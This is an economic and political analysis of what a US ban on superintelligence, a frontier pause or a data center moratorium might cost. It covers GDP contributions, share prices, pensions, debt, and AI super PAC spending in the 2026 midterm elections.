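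Subtracting imports lowers such figures a lot. In the first quarter of 2026, the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of this, or 35%, after subtracting net imports of computers and parts. Without that subtraction, the contribution would have been 1.18 points, or 56%. David Sacks's broader figure for the same quarter was 75%.

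| Estimate | Period | AI's contribution | Subtracts imports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, 2025 | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | No |
| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | 75% of growth | No |
| Federal Reserve economists | First quarter of 2026 | 35% of growth | Yes |
| Federal Reserve economists | Last quarter of 2025 | 0.14 percentage points of growth | Yes |
| Furman, 2026 | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | GDP 0.3% higher | Yes |

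Two banks' estimates are similar to the Federal Reserve economists' figure for early 2026. According to Ma (2026), in *Forget the House and the Senate*, JPMorgan attributes about a fifth of the past year's growth to AI investment, and ING expects AI investment to account for a third of growth in 2026.

Furman's latest estimate is lower still as a share of growth. At 2% a year, the economy would have grown by about 4.5% between mid-2024 and the autumn of 2026, and his 0.3% is a fifteenth of that. His simulation covers a longer period than the quarterly figures and allows for the investment that higher interest rates displaced, so it is more useful to a legislator, who needs to know how much smaller the economy would be without the boom. Furman cautions that it is only one model. It also leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which he considers small so far.

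AI investment's large share of economic growth is also hard to sustain. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so if companies spent the same record sum every year, its contribution to growth would soon fall to about zero, even without a ban.

### Three scopes

The loss also depends on what the law stops. Legislators have proposed measures that would affect quite different parts of the industry.

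| Measure | What it stops | What can continue | Spending most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence alone | Building systems that meet the definition | Selling today's AI and training better models short of the line | Projects that pay off only if AI becomes superhuman |
| Ban plus a pause on frontier development | Also, training any model above a set amount of computing | Selling existing models, and research on small ones | Computing that companies use for development |
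| Moratorium on data centers | New construction, whatever its purpose | Frontier research in existing buildings | Construction and power equipment |

A ban on superintelligence alone, like Alex Sobel's, would not require companies to switch off any machine they now use, as long as no existing model met the definition. Any initial cost would come from investors changing their plans.

The cost of a pause depends on how companies divide their computing between developing models and serving users. Large companies rarely publish the split. Alphabet's finance chief told analysts in February that most of the company's capital expenditure would go toward computing for its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, and toward meeting demand from cloud customers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The report gives no proportions. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing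 for research and training and about $2 billion on serving users. OpenAI has gained many users since then, and a cloud company such as Amazon would divide its computing very differently.

If development takes half of all computing, and a pause ended all spending on it, the direct loss would be half of 0.6%, or 0.3% of GDP. The loss would be smaller if companies used the idle machines to serve paying customers, and Amazon and Alphabet both describe strong demand from theirs. But companies would then need fewer new machines for a while, so suppliers would lose orders.

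A moratorium on data centers would cut the part of the spending with the largest American share, since only about a tenth of the construction comes from abroad. But it would take effect slowly. Ma explains that most of a data center's economic value lies in the computing equipment, which companies could keep installing in buildings already finished or under construction.

Economists at the Federal Reserve, including Brandsaas and Garcia, forecast that data center investment in 2027 will be $930 billion if developers announce new plans at twice the average pace of 2024–2025, and $360 billion if they announce them at a quarter of that pace. A moratorium that stopped new plans but spared existing ones would presumably leave somewhat less than $360 billion of investment that year. One that also stopped projects under construction would reduce investment far more in its first year.

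A moratorium on data center construction could eliminate thousands of construction jobs without stopping a laboratory from training a superintelligent system in an existing data center. A ban on superintelligence could allow all of that construction to continue. Legislators who want to limit the danger at the lowest economic cost therefore have reason to prefer a narrow ban to a moratorium, although voters in many towns have already approved restrictions on data centers.

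### Whether the Sanders–Casar bill would reach existing AI

The Sanders–Casar bill combines a ban with a pause and may go further than either would alone. Del Schlangen argues in Reason that it would outlaw models that companies already use. The bill lists six precursor characteristics and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed characteristic. By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill would make the leading models illegal.

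Greg Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and even on Schlangen's reading much AI would be unaffected, such as a program that looks for tumors in X-rays, which cannot hack into anything. But the sponsors described the general-purpose models that companies are spending the most to develop, and losing those would remove present income as well as future products.

A court might read the list more narrowly, but companies would be reluctant to count on that because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Lenders worried by the word "fund" might also stop financing a developer long before any court ruled on what the bill means.

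Losing today's models would, at least at first, hurt the companies that sell them much more than the whole economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve in mid-2026 and found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on employment and productivity were small. They also found that use was growing fast, so a law that removed today's models would cost more each year that Congress delayed it.

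In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar later called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly designing and building better AI) and said he thought some Republicans might support it. Such a law could leave chatbots and coding tools on sale. Its economic cost would depend on where Congress drew the line between an AI system that helps researchers and one that replaces them. The existing bill offers little guidance, because it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and, as Schlangen points out, never defines it.

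### Whether investors would keep building

Even a narrow ban could sharply reduce investment if companies are building mainly for the AI they hope to have later. Carollo and colleagues attribute the investment boom to both current and expected demand, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

Companies' statements to investors suggest that existing services matter a great deal. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it presents its results, and the latest count for Amazon and Alphabet was zero. Amazon talked about customers moving ordinary computing and AI work to its cloud, which it believes can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, told shareholders that Meta had reached major milestones toward "personal superintelligence for everyone" (Meta, 2026). His main example was Muse, a personal agent that is already on sale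 and might be legal under a ban. Whether a company uses the word is therefore weak evidence of whether a ban would affect it, since Amazon can also plan for much more capable AI without using it.

A better test is whether the equipment would pay for itself under a ban within its useful life. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, about 65% of it (roughly $33 billion) on servers and networking equipment that generally last six years. That equipment has to bring in about $5.6 billion a year to cover its purchase price, plus enough for electricity and staff. The purchase would make sense even under a ban if demand for today's kind of AI covered those costs, but not if Alphabet needs better models to attract the customers. Buildings last between seven and 40 years, so investors in them have to rely on forecasts that look much further ahead.

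The companies' finances suggest they are relying to some extent on growth. Over the past year the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more in the latest quarter than their operations brought in. Companies that expected flat demand would be unlikely to spend this much. But demand for existing models could still grow quickly, because many firms have barely begun to use them.

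Contracts would slow any cut in AI spending after a ban. At the end of September, Alphabet had promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies, and had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Some of these commitments run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Unless the contracts let Alphabet cancel, it would have to keep paying suppliers for a time after a ban, leaving shareholders to fund capacity they might no longer want.

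A credible ban that covered only superintelligence would therefore probably reduce investment without ending it. Its drafters could limit the drop by stating clearly which models remain legal, because investors who cannot tell whether a law covers their product will act as if it does.

### Where the losses would fall

A national loss of 0.3% or 0.6% of GDP would be much larger in some places than in others. If data center construction stopped, the Federal Reserve could lower interest rates to encourage other investment, but the new projects might be far from the workers who had lost their jobs. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, whom Ma quotes, named Texas, the Carolinas, Ohio, Illinois and Wisconsin as the places where the November elections mattered most to data centers. Each of those states has two senators, whatever the size of its economy.

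Places that depend on data centers do not always support new ones. Amazon paid $427 million for land in Loudoun County, Virginia, in February 2026. After residents objected, it agreed in October not to build data centers there. It will use most of the site for housing and other development and give $5 million to a housing fund. Loudoun already has many data centers, so it can turn one away more easily. Residents of a poorer county with a single large project might feel differently, particularly if the developer offered to pay for schools and roads.

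CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reported that analysts expected Democratic victories in several races for governor to slow construction. Investment may take a long time to respond. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, reported that analysts still expected strong AI spending in 2027, and Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, doubt only the buildout for 2028 and beyond. A governor who imposed a moratorium in January could therefore claim credit with voters well before most of the economic cost arrived. A ban on superintelligence would not have that advantage if share prices fell the day it passed.

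Much of the damage would fall outside the United States. If three-quarters of the spending goes on imports, the companies that make chips and servers in Asia stand to lose more sales than American builders do. Asian governments would have a say in a treaty and could ask for compensation or a slower timetable.

### If building continues or stops by itself

Delaying a ban until the danger is clearer would probably put more economic activity at risk, because AI investment is expected to grow. Van Nieuwerburgh expects investment in AI data centers and power to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than America's canals, railroads or highways took during their booms. With the same 25% domestic share, that would be 0.9% of GDP a year, 50% more than today. In Furman's simulation, the boost to GDP levels off at about 0.45% by the end of 2028 if spending stays at the share of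 GDP it should reach this year, and rises to 0.7% if that share keeps growing by half a percentage point a year.

Building could also stop without any law. AI shares fell in October because investors feared that the boom was ending. *'A major risk to the global economy'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that economists at Bank of America regard a lasting AI downturn as a major risk to the world economy. In Furman's model, the end of the building boom and the loss of related share-price gains would together take about half a percentage point off American growth in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. That would be unpleasant but far from a recession. Imports help reconcile the two assessments, since a collapse in orders would hit exporting countries harder than the United States.

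A ban would cost much less after such a crash, though legislators might still hesitate to restrict an industry that was laying people off. The worst time to pass a ban would be just before a crash that was coming anyway, because voters would be unable to tell how much of the downturn the law had caused.

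## What share prices, pensions and debt add to the cost

A ban could cost the economy more through the stock market than through lost construction. Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but in October 2026 the shares of AI-related companies were worth nearly as much as the United States produces in a year. When share prices fall, shareholders spend less and pension funds run short. Falling prices can also expose companies that have borrowed too much.

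### Who owns the AI companies

Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, calculated in October that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The list is broad, including eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, and a power company could still sell electricity if Congress banned superintelligence. But the concentration is unusual even for technology companies, whose share of the index in June was already well above its dot-com peak, according to The Business Times' *US tech stocks’ market dominance presents new risks* (2026).

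A Bloomberg analysis, summarized in Chinese by 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), put Nvidia's market value at more than $5 trillion, about 8% of the index. That implies the index is worth roughly $65 trillion and Bianco's 41 companies a little over $30 trillion.

In mid-2025 American households had about 45% of their financial assets in shares, including those held through funds and pensions, according to the Federal Reserve. The Fed's 2022 survey of family finances found that 58% of families owned shares, including about a third of families in the bottom half by income and 95% of those in the top tenth. But the wealthiest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of all household shareholdings, and the poorer half own about 1%. Rich people would therefore bear most of the losses in a crash, but a majority of families would lose something.

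Many of those families never chose to invest in AI. An index fund buys shares in every company in an index in proportion to its market value, so someone who put $1,000 into an S&P 500 fund in October bought about $487 worth of shares in Bianco's 41 companies. Many employers automatically enroll workers in retirement plans that invest their savings in such funds. British workplace pensions often use worldwide index funds, in which American companies make up more than half the value. A British ban would have little effect on those American companies, but a treaty binding the United States would affect British savers too.

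Public pension funds are also exposed to AI companies. The Equable Institute, a pension research group, estimates that American state and local funds hold between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies, or 9% to 11% of their assets (reported in John 2026, *'There is no escaping'*). If those holdings lost half their value, the funds would lose about 5% of their assets.

A retired teacher would normally receive the same pension after such a loss. But the fund's assets would fall further short of the benefits it had promised, and the state or school district would have to raise taxes or cut services to pay in more. Many funds spread investment losses over about five years when they calculate these payments, which would delay much of the increase until after the next election. Savers with individual retirement accounts would see their losses at once.

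Nvidia's recent fall shows how much pension funds can lose on AI shares. Its shares lost 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned under scrutiny over chips that had ended up in China. The stake that California's largest public pension fund reported in June would have shrunk from about $11 billion to $5.8 billion. The shares recovered some of their value after Nvidia reinstated Huang. Equable calculates that Nvidia makes up about 0.7% of all public pension assets, while the Reason Foundation estimates 2.5% for the average fund. Equable's director told John that many trustees do not know how much their funds have in AI.

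### The developers' public listings

Until 2026, ordinary investors could buy shares in Microsoft or Alphabet but not in a company whose main business was developing frontier AI. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, listed in June and raised $75 billion. In November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The $81.3 billion it raised was a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially to list and could do so in 2027.

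Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That is at most about $16 billion, which is small compared with the pension funds' holdings. The whole offering was only about 5% of the company, which was worth $1.5 trillion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Index funds will buy more shares as the indexes they follow add the company.

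The new owners may matter politically out of proportion to their number. A saver with an index fund may never connect a loss to a vote in Congress, but someone who bought Anthropic shares chose the company and would know which law had hurt it. Anthropic's value also depends much more directly on better models than Amazon's does, so a ban could reduce it by a larger percentage.

### From lost wealth to lost spending

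Economists call the effect of share prices on household spending the wealth effect. In a 2021 paper, *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek measured it by comparing American counties. When the national market rose, counties whose residents owned more shares gained more jobs in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, but not in industries that sell nationwide. From this the economists calculated that an extra dollar of share wealth raises spending by 3.2 cents a year.

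The table applies three cents per dollar to AI-related shares worth $30 trillion and GDP of $33.6 trillion.

| Fall in AI-related shares | Wealth lost | Fall in yearly spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 trillion | $90 billion | 0.3% |
| 25% | $7.5 trillion | $225 billion | 0.7% |
| 50% | $15 trillion | $450 billion | 1.3% |

A 10% fall would cost about as much as Furman thinks the whole building boom has added. The figures are somewhat too high for the United States, because foreign investors own nearly a fifth of American shares and some of the lost spending would have gone on imports. But they also leave out the drop in spending by people who lose their jobs when others cut back. Josh Bivens estimates a loss of 0.65% of GDP for every $10 trillion lost, which implies a little over two cents per dollar and would reduce every figure by about a quarter.

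Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, published a much more alarming estimate in *The Economist* in October 2025. She calculated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would erase more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and cost foreign investors another $15 trillion. It would cut American consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by two points, before counting any fall in investment. The simple method, at three cents for each dollar of lost wealth, gives $600 billion on a $20 trillion loss, or 1.8% of GDP, which is close to her GDP estimate.

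In Furman's November 2026 simulation, growth falls by only about half a percentage point in the first year, even counting the end of the building boom. This loss is smaller than in Gopinath's estimate, probably mainly because Gopinath assumed a crash in the whole market, while Furman removed only the share-price gains related to AI.

Recent falls suggest that AI shares can drop a long way without the rest of the market falling too. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.5% because of AI companies, although more of its shares rose than fell, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). A ban would be more likely to produce Gopinath's crash if it also made lenders panic.

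The autumn sell-off is an early test of the wealth effect. AI shares had lost $6 trillion by 16 November, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026). If yearly spending falls by three cents for each dollar lost, that should eventually reduce it by $180 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP. The signs so far are mixed. The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment also fell, consumers grew more cheerful, and the grocer Kroger raised its profit forecast. The effect usually takes a year or more to build up.

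The Fed might be unable to soften such a loss by cutting interest rates. In early December, inflation was high enough that investors expected the Fed to raise rates despite the sell-off. If a ban caused a crash while prices were still rising quickly, the Fed would have to choose between supporting spending and controlling inflation.

### Debt

Borrowing can turn a fall in share prices into a more serious crisis. When a company cannot repay its loans, its lenders lose money too and may stop lending to others. The dot-com crash mostly hurt shareholders and led to a mild recession in the United States, while the 2008 crash began with mortgage debt and led to a severe one.

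The Fed examined AI borrowing closely for the first time in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, gives its main figures:

| Type of obligation or exposure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | over $680 billion |
| Publicly traded debt outstanding | over $1.1 trillion |
| Leases seven large technology companies have signed but not yet begun | over $1 trillion |
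| The same companies' purchase commitments and guarantees | over $2 trillion |
| Largest US banks' exposure to technology, data centers and related borrowers | close to $1 trillion |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some risks twice. The $3 trillion of leases, commitments and guarantees is a maximum, and much of it would fall due over many years.

These arrangements let a large technology company support a building project without borrowing the money itself:

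1. The company signs a long lease on a data center that a developer has yet to build.
2. The developer uses the promised rent to obtain a loan.
3. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders take the riskier parts of the debt.
4. The technology company reports no debt for the project, though it has promised years of rent.

After a ban, Amazon could probably pay its rent from its other businesses. The greater danger comes from weaker borrowers, whose plans depend on rapid growth. Companies that build data centers sold over $43 billion of high-yield bonds between January and mid-October, according to 凤凰网, and technology's share of that risky market reached a record 19.7%.

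Chips often serve as security for loans. Suppose a lender lends $80 million against chips that cost $100 million, and a ban reduces their value to $40 million. If the borrower fails, the lender sells the chips and loses $40 million. If the chipmaker had guaranteed that the chips would sell for at least $60 million, it would have to pay $20 million, and the lender would lose the other $20 million. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, explains that chipmakers do offer such guarantees and often own shares in the companies that buy their chips. One company's failure could therefore hurt its lender, its supplier and its part-owner at once, and Nvidia might be both the supplier and the part-owner.

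Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November that sell-offs can worsen when investors cannot tell who bears the risk. The Fed's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* reports that 87% of the 23 market professionals it surveyed in the autumn named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring, when geopolitical conflict and oil prices ranked first. But banks have close to record levels of capital to absorb losses, and much of their exposure is to very profitable companies. The Fed's evidence gives more reason to worry about private lenders and insurers than to expect a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis.

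### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a government guarantee, or "backstop", could help finance AI infrastructure by lowering borrowing costs. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would have to pay if the borrower failed. After an outcry, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Sam Altman said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though he acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories. David Sacks ruled out a bailout, reasoning that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

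The dispute left the government with no formal duty to rescue AI lenders. It also showed how unpopular a rescue would be, since both OpenAI and the White House disowned the idea within about a day. But Sacks's reasoning applies only to the failure of one company. A ban would hit all the leading developers at once, and none could take over another's leases or loans. Because the government would have caused the losses by law, it would find it harder to tell insurers and pension funds that they had made a bad investment.

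Officials who expect those demands have a reason to avoid a ban, apart from the government's own shareholdings and tax receipts. They could reduce the danger beforehand by requiring large lenders to disclose their AI exposure and hold more capital against it.

### What share prices reveal about a ban

No established market report appears to have blamed a fall in AI shares on Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill, either when they announced it on 3 September or when they released the text on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that day that the bill faced "long odds". Investors may have ignored it for that reason, or because they thought even a successful ban would cost the companies little.

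Share prices alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. In a simple model, a bill lowers a share's price by the increase in the chance of a ban multiplied by the loss the ban would cause. If a ban would halve the price and the bill raises the chance of a ban by two percentage points, the share falls 1%. It also falls 1% if a ban would reduce the price by a tenth and the bill raises the chance by ten points. A fall that small would be hard to notice in Nvidia's share price, which fell about 8% on 4 December for other reasons.

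An independent estimate of the odds of a ban, such as one from a prediction market, would help researchers work out from share prices how much investors expect a ban to cost them. If the odds rose by ten percentage points in an hour and AI shares fell 3%, investors would apparently expect a ban to cost them about 30%. Researchers could also compare companies to see which policy investors fear. Anthropic should lose a much larger proportion of its value than Microsoft if investors fear a ban on superintelligence, while data center builders and power companies should fall most if investors fear a moratorium on data centers.

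The November elections at first produced the second pattern. On 4 November the power company Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which supplies data centers, fell 13%, while Nvidia slipped 3% and some of the biggest technology companies rose (Gioino, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, 2026). The next day the whole sector fell. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq lost more than 5% as investors worried about a Democratic Congress and new limits on data centers. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies closed down more than 1,800 points, according to CBS News' *Dow sheds more than 1,800 points as midterm results spur investor exodus* (2026).

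That is the best evidence so far that AI politics can move share prices a lot. By Thursday afternoon American shares had lost about $3 trillion. If that loss lasted, it would reduce yearly spending by about 0.3% of GDP. But investors were reacting mainly to data center limits and regulation in general, and weak results from some technology companies, along with Asian markets, had also lowered prices. Four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors still rose that day.

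Share prices also leave out most of what a ban is supposed to achieve. An investor who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone cannot make money by being right, so a fall in AI shares reflects the profits a ban would cost but almost none of the value of the lives it might save.

By early December investors had other reasons to sell. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years. Suppose AI-related shares lost half their value without a new law. A ban that then halved them again would destroy $7.5 trillion of wealth instead of $15 trillion, and the objection based on people's savings would be half as strong.

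A company that borrowed $10 billion still owes $10 billion after its shares collapse, and it has less chance of raising new money to repay the debt. Savers would lose less from a ban passed soon after a crash, because their shares would already have fallen, but the ban could bankrupt borrowers that might otherwise have survived. That danger would fall once lenders had written off the bad loans.

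## Whether political spending has changed votes and laws on AI

The largest network of AI super PACs won very little in the 2026 elections. AI companies have done better at weakening bills, mostly through lobbying. Their biggest success, the veto of a California safety bill in 2024, came almost a year before that network existed.

### The networks and their donors

Koltai found in federal filings that Leading the Future, which wants one light national law to override the states' AI laws, has received $125 million from Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. It pays for advertisements through two super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it took in no new donations between July and September, as the election approached, and that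 Brockman pulled a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected.

Meta has its own committees, which concentrate on state elections because states have passed most of the country's AI laws. They support candidates of both parties who favor light regulation of AI. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported in October that Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had set aside for the midterms.

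Public First wants binding safety rules for the companies that build frontier AI. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million to one of the group's super PACs. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using Anthropic's money on elections. The nonprofit still passed about $24 million to three super PACs, by Koltai's figures. It does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell whose money paid for the super PACs' advertisements.

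Two newer groups attack politicians who side with the industry. Guardrails Alliance draws on teachers' unions and people who work in AI. Tomorrow Together is led in part by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. According to Gage, both groups think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself.

None of these networks campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Public First's best-known donors run a company that is trying to build very advanced AI, and the newer groups want to make the industry's money a liability for candidates. A victory for either therefore helps the cause of regulation, but it is weak evidence of how a candidate who wanted a ban would fare.

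### Federal lobbying

Companies have to report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's latest figure. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, gives totals for the first half of the year.

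| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | about $7.5 million |
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |

The AI developers are catching up with the older technology companies in lobbying spending. Anthropic spent nearly three times as much in the first half of the year as it had a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly twice as much, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as usual. By the second quarter Anthropic was spending more than Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted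 $20 million in spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations between January and March.

These sums are tiny for the companies that pay them. Meta's planned capital expenditure for an average quarter is about 6,000 times its $5.9 million. The companies could easily pay for ten times as much lobbying if their executives thought it would secure the laws they wanted.

The reports also leave out which side a company was on. Anthropic supports some stricter rules, so part of the increase may have paid for lobbying in favor of regulation. The reports exclude lobbying of state governments too, although states have made most of the decisions so far.

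### The model copied from Fairshake

Leading the Future borrowed its strategy of keeping a large reserve to deter opponents from Fairshake, the super PAC network behind the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign. Andreessen Horowitz is a major donor to both. Fairshake's advertisements attack a few prominent opponents on whatever subject voters care about, which is rarely cryptocurrency. The network also spends smaller sums supporting many candidates of both parties who are almost certain to win. This spending rewards allies and produces a high success rate, which Fairshake publicizes.

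Fairshake plausibly changed federal law. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens that keep a fixed value against the dollar. The crypto industry wanted the law, and 18 Democratic senators voted for it less than a year after Fairshake helped defeat their colleague Sherrod Brown. But Donald Trump and the Republican leadership also wanted it, and few voters had strong views about stablecoins, so a senator could support the bill without angering many people at home.

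The strategy worked much less well in 2026. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to losing campaigns. Brown returned to the Senate even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him, the most it has ever spent on one race.

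### The 2026 results

News reports often combine AI and crypto spending, which makes AI money look bigger than it was. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $250 million from both industries, about $170 million of it from crypto groups. In the competitive races decided by the morning after the election, the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But most of the losing money went to Ohio, and AI groups had spent only about $7 million of the losing total, going by White's figures for each race.

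Estimates of AI super PAC spending on congressional races range from $72 million to $79 million. According to Gage's figures, which come from federal filings, groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million and groups that favor light regulation spent $27.9 million. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that was not true of congressional races.

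Most of the money went into primaries. Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. One of the candidates there was Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). These figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total for the race.

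Bores, whom Leading the Future had chosen to oppose, lost to Micah Lasher. But Hashim and Irwin point out that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores lost even though Public First, which backed him, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Nobody knows how he would have done if neither group had spent money on the race.

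The networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were sure to win. The competitive race it spent the most on was in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Estimates of what it spent on her range from $3.2 million in federal filings to $4.8 million in press reports. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

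| Group | What it wants | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Its Republicans lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. A Florida Democrat it backed won, as did its candidates in safe seats. |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Light regulation, through Republicans | All four Senate candidates it supported lost |
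| Public First | Stricter rules, through both parties | Its Democrats won. Most of its Republicans lost. |
| Tomorrow Together | Punishing the industry's allies | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Making AI money a liability | All five candidates it opposed lost |

### Separating the money from the Democratic wave

Party explains these results better than AI money does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Hashim calls the election their best since Watergate by some measures. Of the nine Public First-supported candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, Public First and Leading the Future backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, won.

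All six of Tomorrow Together's targets were Republicans. If each had an 80% chance of losing without the group's spending, and the races were independent, all six would lose about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26). The true chance would be higher because a national swing moves many seats together. A group that picks vulnerable opponents in a good year for its own party can therefore see all of them lose even if its advertisements have no effect.

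Gage combines the records of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance to get 11 wins out of 11, but this counts the defeat of the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Ten candidates lost, nine of them Republicans. The other was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat is harder to attribute to the wave, though it is only one race.

Leading the Future's victories in safe seats are no better evidence that its spending changed votes, because those candidates would have won anyway. Hashim and Irwin found that $200,000 went to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, so not all of the money went to opponents of regulation.

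Earlier research gives some reason to expect political spending to have more effect in primaries than in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments on methods such as mail, phone calls and canvassing. On average, these methods changed almost nobody's choice of candidate in a general election, where most people vote for their usual party. Campaigns had more effect in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party. Leading the Future may therefore have been sensible to spend on primaries, even though the candidate it spent the most to defeat lost to someone with similar views.

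It is also unclear how many people voted on AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes an October poll in which voters could name any issue as the most important to their vote, and fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers. Yet *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Much of the gap arises because the polls asked different questions. Someone who votes mainly on the cost of living but also blames data centers for a high electricity bill would count only in the second poll.

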